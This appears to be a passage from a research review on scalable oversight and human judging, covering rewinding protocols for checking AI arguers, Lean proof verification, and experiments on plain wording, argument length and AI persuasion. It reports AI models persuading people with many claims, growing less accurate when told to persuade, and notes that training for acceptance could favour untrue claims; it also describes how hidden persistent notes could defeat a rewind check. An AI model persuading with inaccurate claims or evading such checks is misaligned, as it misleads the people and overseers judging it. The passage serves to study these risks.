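One proposal for making human judgments more robust is to ask several people and take the majority view. This helps with a single question, but much less with a contract in which every clause must be fair. With 1,000 clauses and five readers for each, three wrong answers out of 5,000 could hide a bad clause.

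The method has several versions. One protects the judge against any cheating arguer, however much computing power it has, but can require many rounds of questions. Another needs only a few rounds but relies on cryptography, so it protects the judge only against arguers with limited computing power. If the answers come from a source with the right algebraic structure, such as a suitably encoded database, the judge needs to look up only one of them.

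*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient method for when the arguer is an AI model running on a computer that the judge controls. The judge saves the model's state once it has settled on its encoded text, then asks for one symbol of it. Before asking for another, the judge restores the saved state. The model then has no memory of the earlier question and can't adjust its answer to fit, which has the same effect as making it write out the whole text in advance.

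Rewinding does this without cryptography, which relies on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should depend on such assumptions now that AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny.

The method still requires a robust calculation, and for most calculations the judge's computer must process the full description once in advance. The model must also be unable to store notes that survive a rewind. A shared file or an open internet connection could break the guarantee.

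A test of how much computing work the judge and arguer must do used a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and is right 59% of the time. The calculation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. As the number of sets rose from 256 to 67 million, the judge's typical number of checks stayed between 74 and 80, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as a direct calculation would, while the arguer took about 60 times as long.

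The researchers had picked images on which the vote was not close, so typically about 31% of the answers could be wrong without changing the result. By the same formula, a vote that could tolerate only 1% wrong answers would need about 2,800 checks. The judge was also a computer program. A person could answer the sampled questions but would need a machine to do the algebra.

### A checker that reads everything

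A single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so a judge can't assess the proof from a random sample of its steps. Lean and other proof verifiers check every step, so they work without an opponent to point out errors.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written out for independent checkers, came to 175,187 files totaling 62 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads and another took 28 minutes on 80. A third checker had a default time limit for each computation. Five files exceeded the limit, and all five passed when Sutherland raised it. If he had treated timeouts as rejections, he would have rejected correct steps.

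Five days after the original, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted the version of about 76,000 lines, which is more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Six checkers accepted it, so shortening the proof did not change the verdict.

An earlier attempt to shorten it shows why this was safe. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers used software to delete code that the final theorems didn't seem to need. They could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Lean can't fill gaps, so if someone cuts a necessary step, the proof fails and the author knows to restore it. The mayor had no such warning when the engineer dropped the step about still loads. Shortening a formal proof can't make a working checker accept a false theorem, though the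 checker may reject a true one.

Checkers can also be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean that undermined Lean's guarantee. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore relied on several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks also ran on an inert copy of the files, so malicious code in the originals could not interfere.

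People still have to read the theorem's statement to check that it means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is a single line about where a certain function equals zero, plus the definitions it uses. Experts had examined that line as part of Lean's mathematical library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Without this comparison, a successful check can be misleading. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some accompanied by Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that in about 38 of the 290 papers with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. A reader who knew only that the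 paper came with checked code could easily accept the main result because of a proof of something else.

Most arguments, including the one about the bridge, are only partly mathematical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Lean could check the engineer's vibration equations, while the two sides debated how likely those equations are to describe this bridge.

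## Experiments on plain wording for lay readers

In a debate about how well the vibration equations describe this bridge, the engineer could say either "resonance" or "swinging in time". Psychologists have studied how such choices of wording affect readers who lack the training to judge a claim. They write an easy and a difficult version of the same argument and compare readers' reactions.

In two experiments reported in *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), laypeople found easy arguments more persuasive than difficult ones, felt more confident in their own evaluation, and were less inclined to consult an expert. This combination is called the easiness effect, and later studies mostly measure the same three outcomes.

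### Technical terms against everyday words

Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, used a typical design. They asked 43 German university students to advise an imaginary friend who was writing an essay on the causes of climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words, each arguing that a particular factor was a major cause. The difficult versions contained many technical terms and abbreviations, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words. Both versions stated the claim in plain language, so every reader could tell what the text was arguing for. In a pilot study, comprehensibility ratings for the two versions differed by 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations, which is a large difference.

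The researchers also varied whether the claim fitted the students' beliefs. All 43 strongly believed that people are the main cause of climate change. Two of the texts attributed climate change to human activities (methane emissions and deforestation), and the other two to natural causes (solar activity and the Earth's orbit). The table gives the students' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Claim fits beliefs, easy text | Claim fits beliefs, difficult text | Claim conflicts, easy text | Claim conflicts, difficult text |
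|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

When the claim fitted their beliefs, students who had read the easy text agreed with it more, trusted their own judgment more, felt less need for an expert and found the author much more credible. When the claim conflicted with their beliefs, none of these differences was statistically reliable. Scharrer and colleagues concluded that easy wording sways people only towards claims they already accept. They suggested that a conflicting claim, like a difficult text, reminds readers how little they know about the topic.

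The agreement ratings from before the students read the texts make this conclusion less certain. Relative to these initial ratings, agreement was 0.56 points higher after an easy text than after a difficult one when the claim fitted the students' beliefs, and 0.46 points higher when it conflicted, so plain wording moved agreement by about the same amount in both cases. The confidence and credibility ratings support the researchers' conclusion better, but the researchers acknowledge that a sample of 43 could have missed a small effect.

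The ratings also suggest that the easiness effect arises partly because difficult texts lower agreement. When the claim fitted the students' beliefs, the easy text left their agreement almost unchanged, while the difficult one lowered it by half a point. More than a third of the students mentioned comprehensibility when explaining their verdict on a difficult text, compared with 14% or fewer for an easy one. Agreeing less with a difficult text isn't obviously a mistake, because someone who can't follow the reasons for a claim has been given little support for it.

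### Plain-language summaries

Experiments that swap individual words are well controlled, but real popular writing differs from expert writing in many ways at once. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016) describes an experiment in which Scharrer and three colleagues gave 73 Germans without scientific training real articles from popular and expert magazines. After reading the popular articles, participants trusted their own judgment more and were less inclined to consult someone more knowledgeable. The articles also differed in content, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of wording.

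A plain-language summary is a short, non-technical account of a study that a journal publishes alongside the scientific abstract. *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* (2021) tested 166 people on both kinds of summary from a psychology journal. The participants understood the plain summaries more accurately, found them more credible, and felt more able to make a decision based on them. At least some of their added confidence therefore came with better understanding.

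Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, turned four of these pairs of summaries into animated videos averaging about two minutes. The 179 participants were students in Germany, none studying psychology. Each watched either the four plain-language videos or the four based on the scientific abstracts. The scientific versions kept terms such as "hierarchical regression" and illustrated them, while the plain versions left out the statistics. About half of the students first watched a 4.5-minute debiasing video that explained the easiness effect and its causes and suggested ways to resist it. This two-by-two design had four groups of 35 to 56 students.

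| Rating from 1 to 7 | Plain-language videos | Scientific videos | Difference in standard deviations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 5.68 | 5.13 | 0.67 | 10% |
| Credibility of the study | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.57 | 7.2% |
| Confidence in evaluating the study | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.31 | 2.8% |
| Ability to decide without more information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.16 | 1.0% |

The last column is the share of the variation in ratings explained by the type of video (measured as partial eta squared in the last three rows). Students who watched the plain videos trusted the studies more and felt somewhat better able to judge them. By the usual conventions, the effect on credibility is medium and the effect on confidence is small. The difference in the last row could easily be chance, and these students were no less interested in reading the full paper or watching another video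 on the topic, so there's no clear sign that they wanted to stop looking for information.

All these ratings are the students' own opinions. Salzmann and colleagues didn't test anyone's understanding, so "comprehensibility" in the table means how well the students felt they had understood.

The debiasing video had no measurable effect. Students who had watched it gave ratings only 0.15 points lower for credibility, 0.07 lower for confidence and 0.04 lower for the ability to decide, and it did not reliably shrink the gap between plain and scientific videos. This is fairly weak evidence that such videos can't work. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with a drop of almost half a point in credibility, and several of the videos that reduced other biases in earlier research lasted half an hour or more. It's also unclear that a drop would have been an improvement, because the students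 watched accurate summaries of published studies, and a video that made them more suspicious of everything might have made their judgments worse.

### Why easy text might seem more believable

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations, which could both be right. One is processing fluency, the feeling of ease that accompanies a mental task. When a sentence is easy to read, its content feels familiar and pleasant, and people mistake that feeling for a sign that the content is true. A mayor who reads "the deck swings in time with the marchers" may believe it partly because the sentence is easy to read.

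The other explanation is that readers misjudge how complex the subject is. The mayor understands the sentence and concludes that bridge vibration must be simple enough for anyone to assess. This mistake would mainly affect readers' confidence and their wish to consult an expert, because it is about how much knowledge a good verdict requires.

In 2014, Scharrer and colleagues told readers that a topic was complicated, but this only partly removed the effect, which suggests that misjudged complexity is not the full explanation. Fluency doesn't easily explain all the results either. Salzmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read abstracts more slowly in a serif typeface but found them clearer and of higher scientific quality. None of these experiments cleanly separates the two explanations.

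More charitably, readers may treat clear writing as modest evidence that the author understands the subject. That habit could be reasonable when authors are trying to inform, but it would be a poor one when anyone can have a language model rewrite a bad argument in clear prose.

### Plainly worded falsehoods

Easy wording matters most to a judge when the argument is wrong. In *Watch Out*, Scharrer, Pape and Stadtler (2022) gave 41 people without medical training short online texts that argued for made-up health claims. Some texts were easy and others difficult, and some carried a warning that independent fact-checkers disputed the information. The warnings made readers agree less with the claims, find the texts less credible and feel more inclined to consult an expert. But the easy texts were more persuasive than the difficult ones, with or without a warning.

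The warning seems to have raised the readers' threshold for accepting claims without removing the advantage of plain wording. A judge who heeds such a warning will reject more claims overall, but will still be more likely to accept a falsehood when it is worded plainly than when it is worded obscurely. With only 41 readers, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in the advantage of plain wording.

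Researchers have tried several other remedies, which Salzmann and colleagues review alongside their own.

| Attempted remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Describing the claim as controversial (2013) | Weaker effect on agreement and confidence, but not on credibility or the wish to consult an expert |
| Describing the topic as complex (2014) | Partial reduction |
| Attributing the text to a source that isn't credible (2019) | Effect persisted |
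| Warning that fact-checkers dispute the text (2022) | Less belief overall, but easy texts kept their advantage |
| Explaining the effect in a short video (2025) | No measurable change |

Both remedies that helped somewhat gave readers information about the particular claim or topic. General advice about the bias helped less, but the only example was one short video, so this comparison is weak.

Warnings can also mislead. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, in which readers relied on warning labels when deciding whether to trust news headlines, even if the labels were mistaken. A label can therefore improve verdicts only if whoever attaches it can reliably tell true claims from false ones, which a judge overseeing a stronger arguer often can't do.

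### When a scientific style is more convincing

Plain wording doesn't always make a text more credible. Some experiments have found a scientificness effect, in which laypeople give more credence to texts that look scientific because they include features such as references and details of methods. *Easiness versus scientificness*, by Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, points out that a plain-language summary may gain trust by being accessible and lose it by avoiding jargon. Replacing technical terms usually makes a text both more accessible and less scientific-looking, so an experiment that changes only the terms measures the net effect on trust.

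Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, varied scientific style and ease of wording separately. They registered their plan in advance and had 1,467 lay readers judge four short research summaries each. A more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. Easier wording had no detectable effect on trustworthiness, regardless of style.

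This result deserves a lot of weight because the sample was more than eight times as large as that of Salzmann and colleagues and more than thirty times as large as those of the climate and health-claim experiments. It casts doubt on whether easy wording raises credibility in general. The earlier results may depend on a bigger contrast between versions, such as the very large one in the climate texts, or on the format. Salzmann and colleagues suggest that cartoons look unscientific whatever the narrator says, which would leave easiness as the main difference between their videos.

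The 2023 experiment is much weaker evidence about the rest of the easiness effect, because trusting a text is different from feeling able to judge it or deciding not to ask an expert. Readers could become more confident in their own judgment without changing their opinion of the author.

Someone arguing for a false claim can exploit either tendency by writing simply for one audience and adding references and details about methods for another.

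### Understanding more and feeling surer

The largest test so far suggests that plain wording can raise readers' confidence more than their understanding, in which case the extra confidence may do harm. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,563 people to read short passages on subjects outside their expertise. Some read the originals, and others read versions that Google's Gemini model had simplified with the aim of losing as little information as possible. Each passage came with two multiple-choice questions.

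Readers of the simplified passages answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for medical research papers and 3.5 to 5.5 points for law, finance, and aerospace and computing. Confidence also rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Based on the published averages, accuracy in the other two subjects, biology and literature, was about two points lower with the simplified text. That drop could be due to chance, but confidence rose reliably in both subjects. Guidroz and colleagues warn that a gain in confidence does not reliably indicate a gain in comprehension.

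Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, found a similar gap between plain summaries of 50 scientific abstracts written by people and those written by a language model. The 150 lay readers rated the two kinds about equally simple, coherent and faithful, and the model's summaries scored as easier on standard readability formulas. Yet readers answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. Individual ratings were somewhat informative, since readers did slightly better on summaries they had rated as simpler, but the average ratings didn't reveal the difference in comprehension between the two kinds.

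Rewording can also change a claim unintentionally. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants rated texts about artificial sweeteners 0.5 to 1.0 points higher for being credible and convincing, on a seven-point scale, after AI models had relayed them. The models had also made cautious statements more assertive, so readers were judging stronger claims as well as smoother prose. The higher ratings therefore can't be attributed to wording alone.

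### Telling true claims from false ones

Even a good comprehension test shows only whether readers know what a text says. A judge has to decide whether the text is right, and most of these experiments can't show whether plain wording helps with that.

If readers accept more true claims when the wording is plain, they may have become more lenient or better at judging arguments. Researchers need to test both true and false claims to find out which. Salzmann and colleagues used only published findings, and the warning-label experiment used only made-up claims, so neither could distinguish the two explanations.

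The climate experiment comes closer to measuring accuracy, because the claims about natural causes contradict the scientific consensus and the claims about human causes agree with it. Plain wording moved agreement by about the same amount for both, so it barely changed how well the students separated the two. However, all the students already held the correct belief, so they could reject the wrong claims without finding flaws in the arguments. People who began with no opinion, or with the wrong one, might have reacted differently.

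*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) includes a better design for this purpose, though it varied the framing of claims and not their difficulty. Participants made 2,400 judgments about true and false claims, which were either in their original wording or reframed, for example to appeal to emotion or prestige. Framing changed how often people accepted false claims but did not reliably change how often they accepted true ones. If plain wording worked the same way, it would reduce accuracy whenever it led people to accept more false claims. However, the evidence for a difference between true and false claims is weak, because the effect on false claims only just reached statistical significance and the effect on true claims was roughly similar in size.

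Plain wording may also improve judgment, because a reader who can't untangle a sentence can't tell whether its reasoning is good or bad. In an experiment on advertising, *The relation between syntactic complexity and advertising persuasiveness* found that strong claims prompted fewer supporting thoughts, and persuaded people less, when the sentences were complex. Obertynski (1996), in *The effects of language complexity in a counterattitudinal appeal to laypeople*, had 167 students listen to a speech on a legal issue in simple or complex language. Students' attitudes were related to their favourable thoughts about the issue after either version, but to their unfavourable thoughts only after the simple one. This suggests that the students made more use of their own objections when they could follow the speech, although a correlation can't establish that. Obertynski had also meant to compare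 strong arguments with weak ones, which would have tested directly whether plain wording improves judgment, but the two sets of arguments did not differ as intended.

None of these experiments compared a plainly worded wrong argument with a difficult correct one. The mayor faces that choice if the engineer insists on saying "resonance" while the councillor talks about sandbags. If readers penalise difficulty, the engineer starts at a disadvantage unrelated to the bridge. Rewording the correct argument would reduce that disadvantage, as long as the rewrite keeps the step about still loads.

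## Experiments on how much to say

Even with plain wording, the engineer still has to decide how many of the ten steps to keep. The common advice to keep arguments short has some support from experiments where people choose between an explanation with one cause and an explanation with two. In most other experiments, people found the fuller version at least as convincing.

### One cause or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. When students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

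This is a sensible choice if the diseases are equally common. Suppose each affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, and having one doesn't change the chance of having another. The chance of having the single disease is then 1 in 15 and the chance of having both of the others is 1 in 225, so the simple explanation is 15 times as likely.

In another experiment, 144 students also learned how common each disease was. In six of the eight versions, the pair of diseases was the more likely explanation, by up to ten to one. Even so, 71% of all the students chose the single disease, and more than a third did so when the pair was ten times as likely.

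The students did respond to the numbers, and gave them roughly the right weight. But they behaved as if the simpler explanation had started with an advantage of about four to one:

$$\frac{\text{share choosing one disease}}{\text{share choosing two}} \approx 4 \times \frac{P(\text{one disease})}{P(\text{two diseases})}$$

Under this rule, for example, students would favour the single disease by about two to one when the pair was twice as likely. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the preference. About 69% of the students solved a problem that required the same kind of calculation, and they were not reliably better at choosing than the others.

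A judge with this habit could side with a wrong one-cause explanation even when the right two-cause explanation is several times as likely. In Lombrozo's last experiment, people could overcome their preference for the simpler explanation when the probabilities unambiguously supported the complex one. An arguer whose correct explanation is complicated may therefore prevent the mistake by stating how much more likely it is than the simpler one, if the judge has reason to trust the figure.

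People can favour the simpler option even when doing so doesn't help. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, showed people a cloud of dots and two shapes, and asked which shape the dots came from. A flexible shape can fit many clouds by chance, so the best strategy is to favour the simpler one somewhat. People did, but when the shapes differed in their number of dimensions, as a point and a line do, they favoured the simpler one more than four times as strongly as they should have. A different group was asked which shape was closest to the centre of the dots, and still favoured the simpler shape, although simplicity is irrelevant to that question. Neural networks trained on the same question showed almost no such bias.

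The alien example may also exaggerate how much people like simplicity in general. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults on explanations with different causal structures. They strongly preferred simpler explanations when the causes had to explain two independent effects, as in Treda's case, but only modestly when one cause competed with two that jointly produced a single effect. With another structure, they preferred the more complex explanation.

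In work by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, described in Neuroscience News, people focused on visible causes and ignored absent ones, which made simple explanations feel complete. This may be one reason people prefer them. If judges treat arguments the same way, the mayor may not notice that the engineer has left something out.

All these experiments count causes, not words, so a preference for few causes doesn't imply a preference for short arguments. The councillor's case rests on a single consideration, weight, but it could fill a long report. One sentence could cover the engineer's two main points, that this deck sways easily and that crowds fall into step with it.

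### Explanations as complex as the event

People often want more than one reason when a question comes from real life. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes an experiment in which Zemla and colleagues asked why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One short answer was that ethnic minorities and rural populations were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined the two.

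Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that both groups of researchers were partly right, because people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They tested this with short accounts of fictional events, such as a university having a great year. In one experiment with 286 participants, some read about one sign of success, such as a place in the national top twenty, and others read about three. On a nine-point scale of complexity, participants expected a satisfying explanation to score 4.95 for the simple accounts and 5.59 for the complex ones.

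In another experiment, 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. They tended to prefer fuller explanations, especially for complex events. With each extra point of complexity in the explanation, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for complex events and 0.24 for simple ones.

These results can fit with Lombrozo's. Nearly all of the explanations gave only one or two causes, and the more complex ones described those causes in more depth, so people may like explanations that describe a few causes in detail. The researchers sampled explanations that people had written freely, so the fuller ones could also have been better in other ways. Since the events were invented, none of the explanations was right or wrong, and the ratings don't show whether the preference leads to good judgments.

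Complexity matching means the mayor's view of the problem could matter. A mayor who thinks a bridge either holds a weight or doesn't may find the engineer's ten steps overcomplicated and the sandbag test about right. The engineer might need to show that a marching crowd is a complicated load before a complicated explanation seems appropriate.

Lim and Oppenheimer also cite reviews by O'Keefe that pooled many experiments on persuasion. People favoured arguments that refuted the opposing view over ones that only acknowledged it. They also favoured well-developed arguments with named sources and explicit conclusions, even when these were longer. The step about still loads refutes an opposing view, so cutting it may have made the engineer's case less persuasive as well as less informative.

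### Short myths and long corrections

People who fight misinformation have worried that a short myth will outlast a long refutation. *The Debunking Handbook Part 3* (Cook, 2011), from a guide by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, calls this the "overkill backfire effect", the idea that too many counterarguments can leave people believing a myth more firmly than before. Readers might find a long rebuttal too much effort and give up, or they might suspect that anyone who argues so hard is biased.

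Lewandowsky later helped Ullrich Ecker and two other colleagues test the idea in three experiments, which Flynn and Li summarise in *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions*. Participants read ambiguous claims with different numbers of strong, weak or irrelevant counterarguments. Four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did, and sometimes more, depending on how strong they were. The larger number never strengthened belief in the claim. Irrelevant counterarguments didn't reduce belief or weaken the effect of the relevant ones.

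This is fairly good evidence against the overkill effect for rebuttals of up to six points, but much weaker evidence about a rebuttal of sixty points or about readers who can stop whenever they like. Flynn and Li also note that more arguments may not help when a claim is part of someone's identity, because people tend to defend such beliefs by arguing back.

Other work compares corrections of different lengths, from retractions, which only label a claim false, to refutations, which also explain why it is false. Siebert and Siebert (2023) reviewed this research in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* and concluded that refutations work better than retractions, and that more detailed refutations appear to work better than one-sentence ones. Memory may be part of the reason. In *How effective is refuting facts in short or long form*, Flynn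 and Li describe another study by Ecker and colleagues, whose findings suggest that people forget a bare retraction while the myth still feels familiar. The extra detail in a refutation gives people more opportunity to recall the correction accurately.

A very short correction can also leave an event unexplained. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) used a news report about a footballer who will miss an important match. The report first attributes his absence to a failed drug test, which the team chairman later denies. In experiments of this kind, people often keep relying on the withdrawn claim in their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people want a complete account of what happened, and the denial removes the only cause they were given. Siebert and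 Siebert report a recommendation that corrections should therefore include an alternative explanation about as complex as the original claim.

By this reasoning, the engineer should tell the mayor that the sandbag test proves little and also explain what a marching crowd would do to the bridge. Otherwise, the test may remain the mayor's only clear idea of how the bridge behaves.

Prike and colleagues mainly tested whether a correction might backfire by introducing people to a myth they had never heard. Across three experiments with 1,156 participants, corrections didn't backfire in this way immediately or after a week. There was mixed evidence of a backfire when the researchers chose reports likely to make readers sceptical of the correction. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) concluded from four experiments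 that the way a correction is organised may matter less than people have supposed.

The correction studies suggest that adding a few sentences to a correct refutation rarely makes it less effective. But they mostly measured how much a correction reduced belief, which can't show whether longer corrections make people better judges.

### Long replies from persuasive AI

Language models can produce long arguments almost instantly, which makes length easier to study on a large scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

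Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human debater or an AI model, and rated it again. The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second and changed participants' opinions more than the debaters did. The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

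| Who was persuading | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |

The restriction eliminated the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. However, the AI still kept about 70% of its original persuasive effect of roughly 14 points. Its replies were about 55 words, less than a fifth as long as before.

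The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from each. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply might make people less engaged, and they did enjoy the restricted conversations somewhat less. But their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, compared with about 6 for enjoyment, which suggests that the missing content mattered.

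Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims is the main explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion and was a better predictor than the number of words.

One comparison in the same data doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Some of the coached debaters' success must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as choosing better ones or responding more closely to what the other person had written.

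It's also unclear why extra claims persuade. Each one might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the point a listener cares about. People might also treat the number of arguments as a rough sign of a strong case without assessing each one. This last possibility is the most worrying for a judge, because an arguer can add arguments without having a better case.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect as people had. This is mild evidence against the idea that its long replies worked only by leaving listeners no time to think, since an effect produced that way might be expected to fade unusually fast.

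### More claims and more false claims

Listeners in these conversations were poor at noticing false claims. They were barely more likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

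In earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. They randomly assigned the models one of several persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy, supplying many facts and pieces of evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

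The same instruction made the models less accurate. With it, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. By these averages, the instruction led the model to make about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

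The false claims were probably a by-product of saying more. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More broadly, after controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that additional false claims made an argument more persuasive.

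This suggests that lying has no special advantage, which is some comfort to an honest arguer. But a judge who tends to find true and false claims equally convincing has little protection against the false ones. Training a model to win acceptance could lead it to add more claims, whether or not they are true. With the most persuasive combinations of features that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, models made 22 claims per conversation, compared with the usual 5.6, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

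Both sets of experiments show that people struggle to screen individual claims, but they don't measure how accurate the final verdicts were. Participants were forming opinions on policy questions, which usually have no agreed right answer. Someone can also reach a correct conclusion after hearing false claims, or a wrong one after hearing only true claims that leave out something important.

### Longer explanations of right and wrong answers

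Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's verdicts with the correct answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. People read a question and a language model's answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and they correctly answered between 50% and 63% of the questions the researchers selected.

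In the experiment on length, 179 people read answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. With no explanation, the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none.

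The extra confidence didn't come with better judgment. The researchers measured how often a person would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would produce 50%, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured there being no real difference between the two. Under the bell-curve assumptions introduced earlier, these figures correspond to a discriminability of about 0.14 and 0.25, compared with 1.37 for the judge who read the full arguments in the invented example.

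The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78% on the same measure, so the models had useful information that their explanations failed to convey. When the researchers looked only at cases where phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure" matched this internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A few words that accurately conveyed the model's confidence therefore seem to have helped more than a paragraph of reasons. Even then, people who also had to pick an answer themselves didn't pick the right one more often, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

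There are two reasons to be cautious about the result on length. The researchers told the models to sound sure or unsure however confident they were, which could have hidden some of the benefit of a good explanation. The models are also several generations old, and a stronger model might write explanations whose flaws are easier or harder to see. Listeners in the 2026 persuasion experiments still couldn't reliably detect inaccurate claims from much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The task was different, but this makes it less likely that the problem was specific to older models.

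### Who benefits from the missing steps

How much an arguer should say also depends on what the judge already knows. Research on teaching has found that full step-by-step guidance often helps novices learn more but can hinder experts, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that novices can't fill in a missing step from memory, so working it out uses attention they need to follow the rest. Experts can fill it in without effort, so writing it out makes them read unnecessary material and compare it with what they know.

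If this applies to judging, the engineer should give more of the ten steps to a mayor without technical training than to another engineer. The mayor still has only five minutes, so fuller guidance might mean explaining three well-chosen steps properly instead of naming all ten.

However, teaching experiments usually use correct material, and students can also learn an error from a clear worked example. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Fuller arguments may be most useful to the people least able to spot errors in them.

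### Whether length favours true arguments

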